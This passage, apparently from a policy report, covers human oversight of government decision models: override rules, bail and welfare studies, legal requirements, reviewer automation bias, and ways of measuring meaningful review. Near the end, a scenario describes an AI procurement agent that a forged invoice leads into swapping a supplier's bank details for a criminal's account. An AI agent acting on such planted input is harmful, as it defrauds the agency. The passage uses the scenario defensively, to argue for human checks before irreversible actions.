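|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented ground | 250 | 220 | 30 | 88% | Saves 850 |
| Hunch | 550 | 80 | 470 | 15% | Costs 150 |
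| Total | 800 | 300 | 500 | 37.5% | Saves 700 |

Officers' overrides do more good than harm overall, but the agency would do better if officers stopped overriding the model on hunches. It can learn this only if officers record the reason for each override.

The harm from a mistaken override also depends on its direction. Suppose a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong payment. An officer who pays a claim that the model would refuse then needs to be right only 20% of the time to avoid doing more harm than good, while an officer who refuses a claim that the model would pay needs to be right 80% of the time. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence for an override that hurts the claimant.

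Overrides also take staff time. If the time for each one is worth *c*, *p* must exceed (L2 + *c*) / (L1 + L2). In the 4 to 1 example, a *c* of a quarter of a unit raises the required share from 20% to 25%.

The formula is only as reliable as the costs entered into it, which are partly moral judgements. Executives should set them for the whole agency, since otherwise one officer might treat a wrong refusal as a disaster and another as a minor inconvenience. The formula also assumes that overturning a wrong output produces the right decision, but an officer can replace one wrong payment with another. It doesn't apply if the law requires a person to decide.

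### Overrides when the outcome is hidden

To use the formula, an agency has to know which overrides were right, and often it can't find out. If a judge releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice, the court will see whether the defendant returns for trial. If the judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody will know whether the defendant would have returned. Similarly, a fraud team that takes a claim off its list to check will not learn whether the claim was false.

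Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant points for factors such as age and past convictions, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

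The court's shift system assigned judges to cases almost at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone. By comparing strict judges with lenient ones, the researchers estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the judges had released them all. They repeated the estimate for defendants below various risk scores. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a judge could look skilful just by locking up more people. For example, they compared a judge who released 83% of defendants with the algorithm releasing the 83% to whom it gave the lowest scores.

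About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing which recommendations to override at random. But 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm.

Without the near-random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. That range comes from assuming the best and then the worst about every detained defendant. Few agencies have data as good as this court's, so most can't tell from their ordinary records whether overrides help.

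The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to differ in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warning signs noted by court staff. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the better judges put more weight than the weaker ones on mental health, drug use and money, and less on demographic factors such as race.

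This is strong evidence that overrides can do harm, but it comes from one city and an unusually narrow task. Bail judges there are allowed to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, whereas a benefits officer may have to weigh several legal tests. The judges also made most of their decisions from a written report before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything new. An officer who can spend twenty minutes on the phone with a claimant might make better overrides.

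Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Missed court dates and new arrests changed little, and the judges soon went back to overriding recommendations as they had before.

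The results were more encouraging in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault created an accidental experiment. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the report carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it. But the fault made the model read some of its inputs as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

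*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 of these reports. Staff investigated 66% of reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given the label by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. Of the reports they investigated, more than half of those with too low a score led to the county providing services to the family, compared with 15% of the others.

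The staff had two advantages that the bail judges mostly lacked. They could open the original records, which still held the correct data, and they heard the caller's account for themselves. They had also learned the job before the model arrived, so it is unclear whether newer staff would do as well. The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model should have displayed, so it shows that people can catch faulty inputs, but not that they would beat a model that was working properly. Staff still investigated more than half of the families who were labelled by mistake, though some of those reports may have warranted investigation for other reasons.

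### Overrides when every outcome is known

Weather forecasters' edits are easier to judge. The forecast doesn't affect tomorrow's temperature, so an agency can keep the computer's original forecast and compare both it and the edited one with the actual temperature.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology has done this since 2015. Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations*, report that the results varied greatly with the type of forecast. In the Northern Territory's 2016 dry season, forecasters were unknowingly making the automated temperature forecasts worse, because nobody had shown them the scores. In later seasons they left most of the forecasts alone, and short-range accuracy improved by more than one lead day. A gain of one lead day means that a three-day forecast becomes as accurate as a two-day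 forecast used to be.

Forecasters believed they could improve on automated forecasts of extreme heat, and during Australia's "Black Summer" of 2019–20 they did. Their edits made short-range forecasts of extreme temperatures about as accurate as unedited forecasts issued a day later. The usual average across all temperatures didn't show this gain because it included so many ordinary days. An agency that judges overrides only by their overall success rate could likewise miss their value in rare, high-stakes cases and ban them.

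The forecasters also did well when they knew of a specific fault. In south-western Australia, the automated system forecast winds that were too light because some weather stations had instruments at non-standard heights. In the winter of 2023, forecasters corrected for this and gained one to two days of lead time at short range. Computer forecasts have historically taken about a decade to gain one day of lead time.

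An edit that people make every day for the same reason should be built into the model. The bureau found that forecasters were improving the wind forecasts for high mountain peaks, so it interviewed them about their methods and automated those methods. In tests, the automated forecasts were better than the forecasters' own at five to seven days ahead, and automation freed the forecasters for other work. But most of this evidence concerns routine public forecasts. Heatwave warnings were the only warnings the bureau had yet tested in the same way.

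Studies elsewhere also suggest that expert edits can help. *Flare forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre* (2017) found that UK forecasters improved on a model's predictions of solar flares, mainly by lowering probabilities that were too high, though the difference was small on some measures. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) gives an average error of 7.7 knots for official US forecasts of hurricane winds 24 hours ahead, and about 8.9 to 11.1 knots for a range of computer models. The gap is approximate because the storms in each sample were not exactly the same.

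An expert's advantage can also disappear as models improve. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) assessed the National Hurricane Center's forecasts for 2025, the first season it used the new AI models in its daily work. The center's forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go were better than nearly every model's, but Google DeepMind's were slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. By early September 2026, DeepMind's model was ahead of the official forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Human forecasters were still better than the models in 2025 at predicting when a storm would suddenly strengthen. They could see the models' output before issuing their own forecasts, so the figures compare a person using several models with each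 model alone. A forecaster now needs a better reason to depart from DeepMind's track than to raise the forecast wind speed.

### What the law says about human intervention

Some governments require a person to make certain decisions, while others let an agency automate a decision as long as the person affected can ask for a human review. Reviewing decisions only on request costs less, but it helps only people who know that something went wrong and have the time to complain.

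Canada's directive lets federal departments fully automate decisions at impact Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, departments must involve people at defined points and have a person make the final decision. The mitigation discount in Canada's questionnaire can lower a use from Level III to Level II, which removes the requirement that a person make the final decision. That would be a strange result if human review was one of the safeguards that counted toward the discount.

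Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Its aim is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). Companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't specify when overseers should intervene. When a system identifies people at a distance from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

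EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover some contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's scoring could itself count as an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a refusal signed by an officer may still count as solely automated if the officer simply follows the model's recommendation.

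The UK had the same general rule until February 2026, when changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so they would cover many disability claims.

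In the United States, the Executive Office of the President requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" for high-impact uses but doesn't specify how much. Where practicable, these uses must have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. People affected must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and an agency may use its existing appeals process for this. An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum safeguards. The rules don't give people a general right to have a human make the initial decision.

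### Debt orders without a decision-maker

Revenue New South Wales, which collects fines for the Australian state, automated a decision that the law gives to a person. State law lets authorised officials order a bank to take money from the account of someone with an unpaid fine. The agency made 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, after automating the process. Software selected the debtors and sent the orders to the banks, and no official considered whether to make each one.

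People, some of them living on welfare payments, complained to the state's Ombudsman that the orders had emptied their bank accounts. Revenue NSW responded by protecting a minimum balance. It also introduced a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable people and exclude them from the orders.

These changes probably spared many people hardship, but they didn't solve the legal problem. The Ombudsman asked senior lawyers whether the process was lawful, and published their advice in a report on automated decisions in November 2021. The lawyers concluded that the fully automated process was unlawful, because the law gave the decision to an authorised person and no such person had made it. In March 2019 the agency had added a step in which an official approved the orders before they went out. The lawyers had doubts about this step too, since approving a large batch is not the same as considering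 whether to make each order. An Ombudsman investigation published in 2024 also found that the agency had acted unlawfully.

The software that issued the orders mostly followed rules written by people, so an inventory limited to AI might have missed it. Better accuracy wouldn't have helped, because an authorised person still had to decide on each order, even if every debtor owed the money and could afford to pay. Allowing officials to override individual orders wouldn't have been enough either, because an official who looks only at the exceptions hasn't decided the rest.

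### Two written override rules

The Digital Transformation Agency expects people who operate AI systems to be able to decide when to disregard, override or reverse an output. It also tells agencies to document interventions so that they are consistent and fair. A short written rule makes both easier. These rules would suit the benefits agency and the flood agency, assuming that the law lets each use its model in this way:

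| | Benefits claim | Flood warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override | Any trained claims officer | The duty officer |
| Grounds | A wrong input, a case outside the tests, a relevant fact the model lacks, conflicting evidence, or a risk of severe harm | The same grounds, including a faulty gauge or a blocked bridge |
| What to do with a hunch | Look for evidence, and ask a colleague if there is none | Check the cameras and other gauges, and call someone near the river |
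| When one person is enough | To pay a claim, or to pay more than the model recommends | To issue a warning, or to issue it earlier |
| When a second person must agree | To refuse or reduce a payment | To withhold, delay or cancel a warning |
| If nobody else is available | Pay the amount not in dispute and decide the rest the next working day | Issue the warning after ten minutes |
| What to record | The model's version, inputs and output, the officer's decision, the ground, the evidence, the time, and anyone who agreed | The same, in a voice note at the time and in writing within 24 hours |
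| How to check it later | A colleague decides a sample of cases again without seeing either answer | Staff compare the forecast and the warning with the river level |

The benefits rule also requires the officer to make a fresh decision on every claim, because the law gives that decision to a person. The agency's planned treatment for its benefits risk already has a second officer check every cut or refusal, so the rule adds no extra step when an officer overrides the model to cut or refuse a benefit.

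Suppose the model recommends cutting a woman's payment because her employer reported higher earnings. She sends a payslip showing that the employer entered one month's pay twice. The officer corrects the figure and runs the model again, but it still recommends a cut because it compares her current earnings with her earlier, lower ones. The officer can pay her the full amount without a second officer's agreement, recording the payslip as the evidence and "wrong input" as the ground. If the model recommended paying a claim and the officer wanted to refuse it because the claimant "sounded evasive", the rule would require evidence and a second officer's agreement.

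The flood rule is much quicker to apply, because a delay can be as dangerous as a wrong decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that human review can slow down urgent decisions. If the flood agency considers a missed flood 50 times as bad as a needless warning, then by the formula it is worthwhile to issue a warning against the model's advice when the chance of a flood is more than about 2%, and to cancel one only when the duty officer is about 98% sure there will be no flood. So if the model forecasts a peak just below the flood level, but a camera shows branches piling up against the bridge, the duty officer should warn the town without waiting for anyone. If the duty officer thinks a forecast flood is a false alarm, the warning still goes out unless a second forecaster agrees within ten minutes.

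A duty officer can also check a model's forecast against past floods. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a system that compares current rainfall, soil wetness and river levels with those of earlier floods, and estimates a plausible range for the height of the peak. Human forecasters review its results before releasing a warning. An officer could treat a forecast outside such a range as a reason to examine it more closely, but not as proof of an error, since the next flood may be unlike any on record.

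Both agencies should also ask staff for a one-line reason in a random tenth of the cases in which they accept the model's output. If officers have to write a reason only when they disagree, agreeing becomes the easy choice. Asking for these reasons would reduce the imbalance without much extra work. Recommendations already influence decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation that fits the results is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge can expect from a particular decision.

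The records can also reveal unfair overrides. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites sentencing research by Stevenson and Doleac in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. The benefits agency should therefore compare how often officers override the model for different groups, and in which direction. Someone should investigate any large gap, which may have a good explanation, such as worse input data for one group.

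The benefits agency can estimate *p* by having a colleague re-decide 50 randomly chosen overrides each month. If the colleague agrees with the officer in 19 of them, the estimate is 38%, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. If the sampled overrides were all in the claimant's favour, that range would meet the 20% requirement. If they were all against the claimant, it would be well below the required 80%. The agency should therefore sample the two kinds of override separately.

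## Whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

Agencies often rely on human review as the main control on a model. In the benefits agency, an officer decides every claim, yet officers catch only 40% of the model's wrong recommendations. Human review makes a model safe only if four premises hold:

- Reviewers can notice an error.
- They have the information and time to check.
- They have the authority to disagree, and a reason to use it.
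- They treat people evenly.

Human review can leave most of a model's errors uncorrected even when each step of the review usually works. Suppose officers have enough information and time in 70% of cases, notice 70% of the errors in those cases, and act on 80% of the errors they notice. They then correct only 39% of all errors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8). Review may also be uneven, with officers catching most errors but missing those that affect one group.

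### Noticing an error

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that people make both mistakes in aviation and similar monitoring work, and that automation bias also occurs among people who use AI to help with decisions such as medical diagnoses.

Automation bias seems to be weaker when experts do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or gave experts a task unlike their real work. Studies that gave experts a task matching their job found much weaker bias or none.

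Three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, also found no automation bias; the participants in the largest were civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is only partly reassuring, because a reviewer who trusts both too much will still miss errors.

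Reviewers can also reject good advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

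The professionals earned more for picking applicants who had done well in an earlier task, and most would have earned more by always following either model. But even when a model's output clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

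Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of child-welfare caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling risk scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This is sensible if extreme scores are more reliable, but it means that reviewers may not examine a wrong score closely unless it is very high or very low.

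Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and in tasks where the AI was better than people. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both. This is a demanding comparison, since officers with a model could easily outperform officers without one and still do worse than the model alone. But the findings suggest that a reviewer may become less useful as the model improves.

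Reviewers' mistakes therefore come partly from following the model blindly and partly from struggling to tell good advice from bad, as most of the bail judges did. Telling officers to trust the model less would make them reject more wrong recommendations, but also more correct ones.

### Information and time

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a self-learning model that the tax authority used from 2013 to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but according to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, they were not told why an application had a high score. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and an official who saw only the score could not have known this.

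An official who knows only that a file is suspicious will look for something wrong with it. In this scheme officials could often find something, because even a small fault in the paperwork allowed the authority to reclaim a whole year's benefit. Any such fault would have seemed to confirm the model's score, whatever had produced that score. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause. The rules were harsh, and officials targeted many families through investigations of entire childcare agencies.

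Showing officials the reasons for each score might have exposed the use of nationality much sooner, but it might not have stopped them from following the score. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how much gender and nationality counted in the generic model's advice, and the advice still influenced their choices.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. This is another reason to ask officers to explain some of the recommendations they accept, not only those they reject.

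Managers can work out in advance whether reviewers will have enough time. Suppose a fraud model flags 12,000 claims a month, a proper check takes 20 minutes, and each officer has 130 hours a month for checks. The checks take 4,000 hours a month, so the agency needs about 31 officers. If it has only ten, they have 6.5 minutes for each claim, which may be enough to skim the file but not to phone an employer.

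A smaller shortage of officers is easier to overlook. With 28 officers, the agency can check 10,920 flags a month, so the backlog grows by 1,080 a month. After a year it reaches 12,960, more than a month's new flags, and managers will probably start pressing officers to hurry.

Ten officers can check 3,900 flags a month properly. The agency could raise the threshold so that the model flags only that many claims, and pay the other 8,100 without a check. It would lose some money to fraud, but fewer honest claimants would wait for a check and officers could examine each flag carefully. The use case owner should make this choice openly, because otherwise officers will make it themselves by skimming files.

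### Authority and incentives

A reviewer may notice an error and still let it pass. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 participants after the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Reviewers with this attitude offer little protection when a model's errors suit the employer. If a benefits model wrongly refuses claims while the agency is trying to cut spending, an officer may assume the agency wants strict decisions and let the refusals stand.

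Reviewers can also use a model's output to justify what they already wanted to do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes how judges in pretrial hearings, facing heavy caseloads, limited resources and public scrutiny, selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive measures. A count of how often these judges agreed with the scores would not show whether the scores had changed their minds.

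Fear of blame can also discourage officers from disagreeing with a model. They can blame the model if they follow a wrong recommendation, but not if they reject a correct one. Requiring extra approval to disagree adds to this pressure, but doesn't always stop staff from doing so. Workers on the Allegheny County hotline needed a supervisor's approval to disregard a "mandatory" label, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they were still less likely to follow the label when a report carried it by mistake.

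Unclear responsibility makes the problem worse, because a council officer who doesn't know who is responsible for an AI tool won't know where to report its mistakes. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and others involved with AI in UK public services, mainly about how local councils use it. They identified gaps in human accountability and a workforce that wasn't ready for AI, though the interviews can't show how common these problems are.

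### Treating people evenly

Human review can add unfairness to a model's output. In the Dutch experiment with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. This pattern did not appear in the experiment with civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination, so the result may not hold elsewhere or at other times.

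In an experiment reported in Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions*, online workers in the United States struggled to judge the accuracy of a risk score and responded to it differently depending on a defendant's race. Their *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) then tested whether a score also changes how much risk people are willing to accept. They recruited 2,140 people in the United States to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or approving government loans for home improvements.

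The scores made people's predictions more accurate but also changed how they weighed risk against other aims. In the bail task, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which cut government aid by 8.3%. If real officials reacted the same way, a government could lend less without anyone having decided that it should.

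These participants were laypeople, so the effects may not be the same size for officials. But Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one.

A fair model doesn't guarantee fair decisions either. Without advice, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model's advice, they stopped favouring women but still favoured Germans, and with the generic model's advice, they discriminated against women. An agency therefore has to compare both the model's recommendations and the final decisions across groups.

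### Queensland's roadside cameras

Human reviewers reject most of what the model flags in Queensland, where roadside cameras look for drivers who are using a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out the checks before a fine:

| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|
| AI assesses photographs for possible offences | 208.4 million assessments | 1.3% |
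| A person at the camera company reviews each flag | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Two people at the state revenue office review each remaining case | 137,000 | 83% |
| The revenue office issues a fine | 114,000 | |

The company's reviewers see automatically cropped images, which protects the privacy of people in the car. Drivers can contest a fine in court. The state's transport department also audits the AI weekly to check that its results agree with human assessments.

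The company's reviewers rejected about 19 of every 20 flags, so they clearly weren't approving whatever the AI sent them. Several features of the task probably help. The evidence is in the photograph, so a reviewer doesn't need to know why the AI flagged it. Rejecting a flag is also routine, and checking a photograph is quick. If each check took ten seconds, about five full-time staff could review all 2.7 million. If each took 20 minutes, as for a benefits claim, the agency would need almost 600.

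These figures don't measure how many of the 114,000 fines were mistaken. The revenue office rejected 17% of the cases that the company's reviewers had approved, so a single check would have let through thousands of doubtful fines. Some doubtful fines may also get past two more reviewers, especially if an image is misleading. The figures also don't measure how many offences the AI missed, and the weekly audits can find those only if they include photographs that the AI dismissed.

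Reviewers can also miss an error outside the part of the process they examine. Between November 2021 and August 2023, Queensland wrongly gave 1,842 drivers double demerit points, according to Information Age. As a result, 121 drivers temporarily lost their licences and 632 went onto good behaviour bonds. People had reviewed the images before the penalties were issued, but a photograph of a driver without a seatbelt doesn't show how many points the driver should lose. Someone also needs to check a sample of the final penalties.

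### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, set out the main argument against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green examined 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. The policies therefore give false comfort, and they let an agency justify a flawed model by promising that a person will check it, then blame that person when the check fails.

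Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when talk of humans in the loop makes a system look safer than it is. They point out that EU law gives some data rights only to people affected by solely automated decisions, so adding a nominal reviewer could leave people with less protection.

Green would require an agency to show that a model is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public would then review both claims, and the agency would need approval before using the model. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues that human overseers should be used only where they have proved effective for the case in question.

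Much of the evidence behind this argument comes from laypeople in online experiments, and staff with original records and experience can do better, as the Allegheny hotline workers did. Waiting for proof also leaves the old process in place, and that process makes mistakes too. If officers working alone wrongly refuse 5,000 claimants a year and a model with mediocre review reduces that to 2,400, a year's delay means 2,600 more wrongful refusals. Requiring public approval for every low-impact tool would also take up time that agencies need for the dangerous ones.

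These are good reasons to match the burden of proof to a model's impact, but they don't justify using a high-impact model without any evidence that its oversight works. The benefits agency could test its officers before launch by giving each of the 50 a set of 20 old claims with known answers, including four with wrong recommendations. At 25 minutes a claim, this would take about 417 hours, or 11 weeks of one person's time. The agency could then run a pilot that shows officers the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases and compare the results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes methods for such trials when a person makes the final decision.

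### Ways to improve review

Defenders of human review reply that agencies can fix its weaknesses. Many suggest explaining the model's advice better, but the evidence that this helps is weak. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after using the algorithm repeatedly and reading an explanation of how it worked. Showing officers evidence about the case is more promising. If the screen puts a claimant's payslip next to the income figure the model used, an officer can see a mismatch without understanding the model.

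Training may help reviewers catch a model's errors, but the best recent evidence doesn't establish that training made the difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better-calibrated views of AI. The study suggests that training in decision-making and AI can reduce the bias. But West Point selects its students carefully, so the cadets might have done better than the public even without training. An agency could test the effect of training by giving it to a random half of its officers first. The training could use real errors from past claims and include immediate feedback on what officers missed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, were right.

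Protected time is the simplest improvement and probably the hardest to sustain. A manager can promise reviewers 25 minutes a claim at launch, but a backlog or a budget cut will make that promise harder to keep. The agency could agree in advance to reduce the number of flags whenever staff numbers fall.

Agencies can also give more time to doubtful cases. Suppose 50,000 of the benefits agency's 200,000 claims are doubtful and contain 3,000 of the 4,000 wrong recommendations. Officers could spend 55 minutes on each doubtful claim and 15 minutes on each of the others, which takes the same total time as 25 minutes on every claim. If they then caught 70% of errors in the doubtful claims and 25% in the rest, they would miss 1,650 errors a year instead of 2,400.

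This method depends on knowing which cases are doubtful. A model trained before a change in the rules on part-time earnings may be wrong about every part-time worker and still give those claims high confidence scores, which would send them to the 15-minute pile. Officers should therefore also examine a random sample of the claims that look easy.

### Dropping human review, and AI agents

At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left too few staff and too little contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back, but would let them run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a strong risk framework and had analysed its networks.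 Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping people in the loop at the same event.

Rojas is right that ten people can't do the work of 31, but an agency that removes human review because it lacks staff still has to reduce the risk in another way. Tight permissions can do this for some IT tasks, where staff can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version. They do little to protect people from being wrongly refused a benefit, because the model is permitted to refuse claims.

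Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have also questioned human-in-the-loop review as a way to govern AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they consider overall accountability more important. Accountability gives a senior person a reason to find controls that work, but it doesn't catch errors by itself.

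Agents make review harder because they can take many steps between checks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A person who checks only the final result may not see which step went wrong. At 200 such tasks a day, a person who had to approve every step would face 10,000 approval requests and would soon stop reading them.

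Suppose an AI procurement agent reads an invoice, matches it to a contract, updates the supplier's bank details and prepares a payment. An officer approves the payment because the supplier and the amount are correct. But the invoice is forged, and the agent has already replaced the supplier's account number with a criminal's. The officer needed to check the change of bank details, which looked like routine data entry.

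Agencies should therefore place human checks before actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse, such as changing bank details, sending a refusal or deleting records. Software can enforce limits on everything else, for example by blocking payments above a set amount. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) recommends controlling what an agent may do at the moment it acts and recording every handoff between agents. Anyone approving a payment should be able to see the earlier steps that affect it, with unusual ones at the top.

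### Measuring meaningful review

The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a formality. Oversight is "effective" if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. An agency needs measurements to know whether its own review meets these definitions. The benefits agency might use these:

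| Condition | Measure | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Officers notice errors | Share of planted wrong recommendations that they reject | At least 87.5% |
| Officers recognise correct advice | Share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reject | No more than 1% |
| Officers use the evidence | Share of sampled claims in which they opened the documents behind the recommendation | At least 95% |
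| Officers have enough time | Share of claims they decide in under ten minutes | No more than 5% |
| Officers can disagree | Share of rejections that a manager reverses without new evidence | None |
| Officers treat people evenly | Difference between groups in the share of planted errors they catch | No more than five percentage points |

The 87.5% target comes from the agency's limit of 500 wrong decisions a year. Unless the model improves, officers have to catch seven of every eight wrong recommendations to stay within that limit. The agency also has to measure how often officers reject correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. If officers rejected even 1% of correct recommendations, that would be almost 2,000 wrong rejections a year.

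The technical lead can plant errors by copying old claims with known answers, changing the recommendation and mixing the copies in with new claims. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage to test whether screeners notice. The planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, since officers could catch an absurd recommendation without reading the file. Staff also need a reliable way to intercept these claims before a letter or payment goes out.

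Planting 200 wrong recommendations a month would use just over 1% of the officers' time. If officers caught 80 of them, the agency would estimate a catch rate of 40%, and the true rate would probably be between 33% and 47%. That estimate would be precise enough to show that the review falls far short of the target, but each officer would see only about four planted errors a month, too few to judge individuals. The agency would need about a year of results to detect a five-point difference between two groups.

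The share of recommendations that officers override isn't a good substitute for a measured catch rate. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, perfect reviewers would override 2%, but officers who overrode 2% of claims at random would have the same override rate. Review time is also a poor substitute, because an officer can leave a file open while doing something else. The agency should use these figures to help explain a poor catch rate, and enter the measured catch rate in its risk register. If the agency hasn't measured the catch rate, it should not lower its estimate of the residual risk because of human review.

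## What assurance guidance asks for before a model is used

An agency has to test its officers to learn how many of a model's errors they catch, and the best time is before the model has affected anyone. Governments have written a lot of guidance on what to check before launch. Most of it covers similar topics, but nearly all of it leaves agencies to decide how many errors are acceptable.

### Testing, impact assessment, assurance and audit

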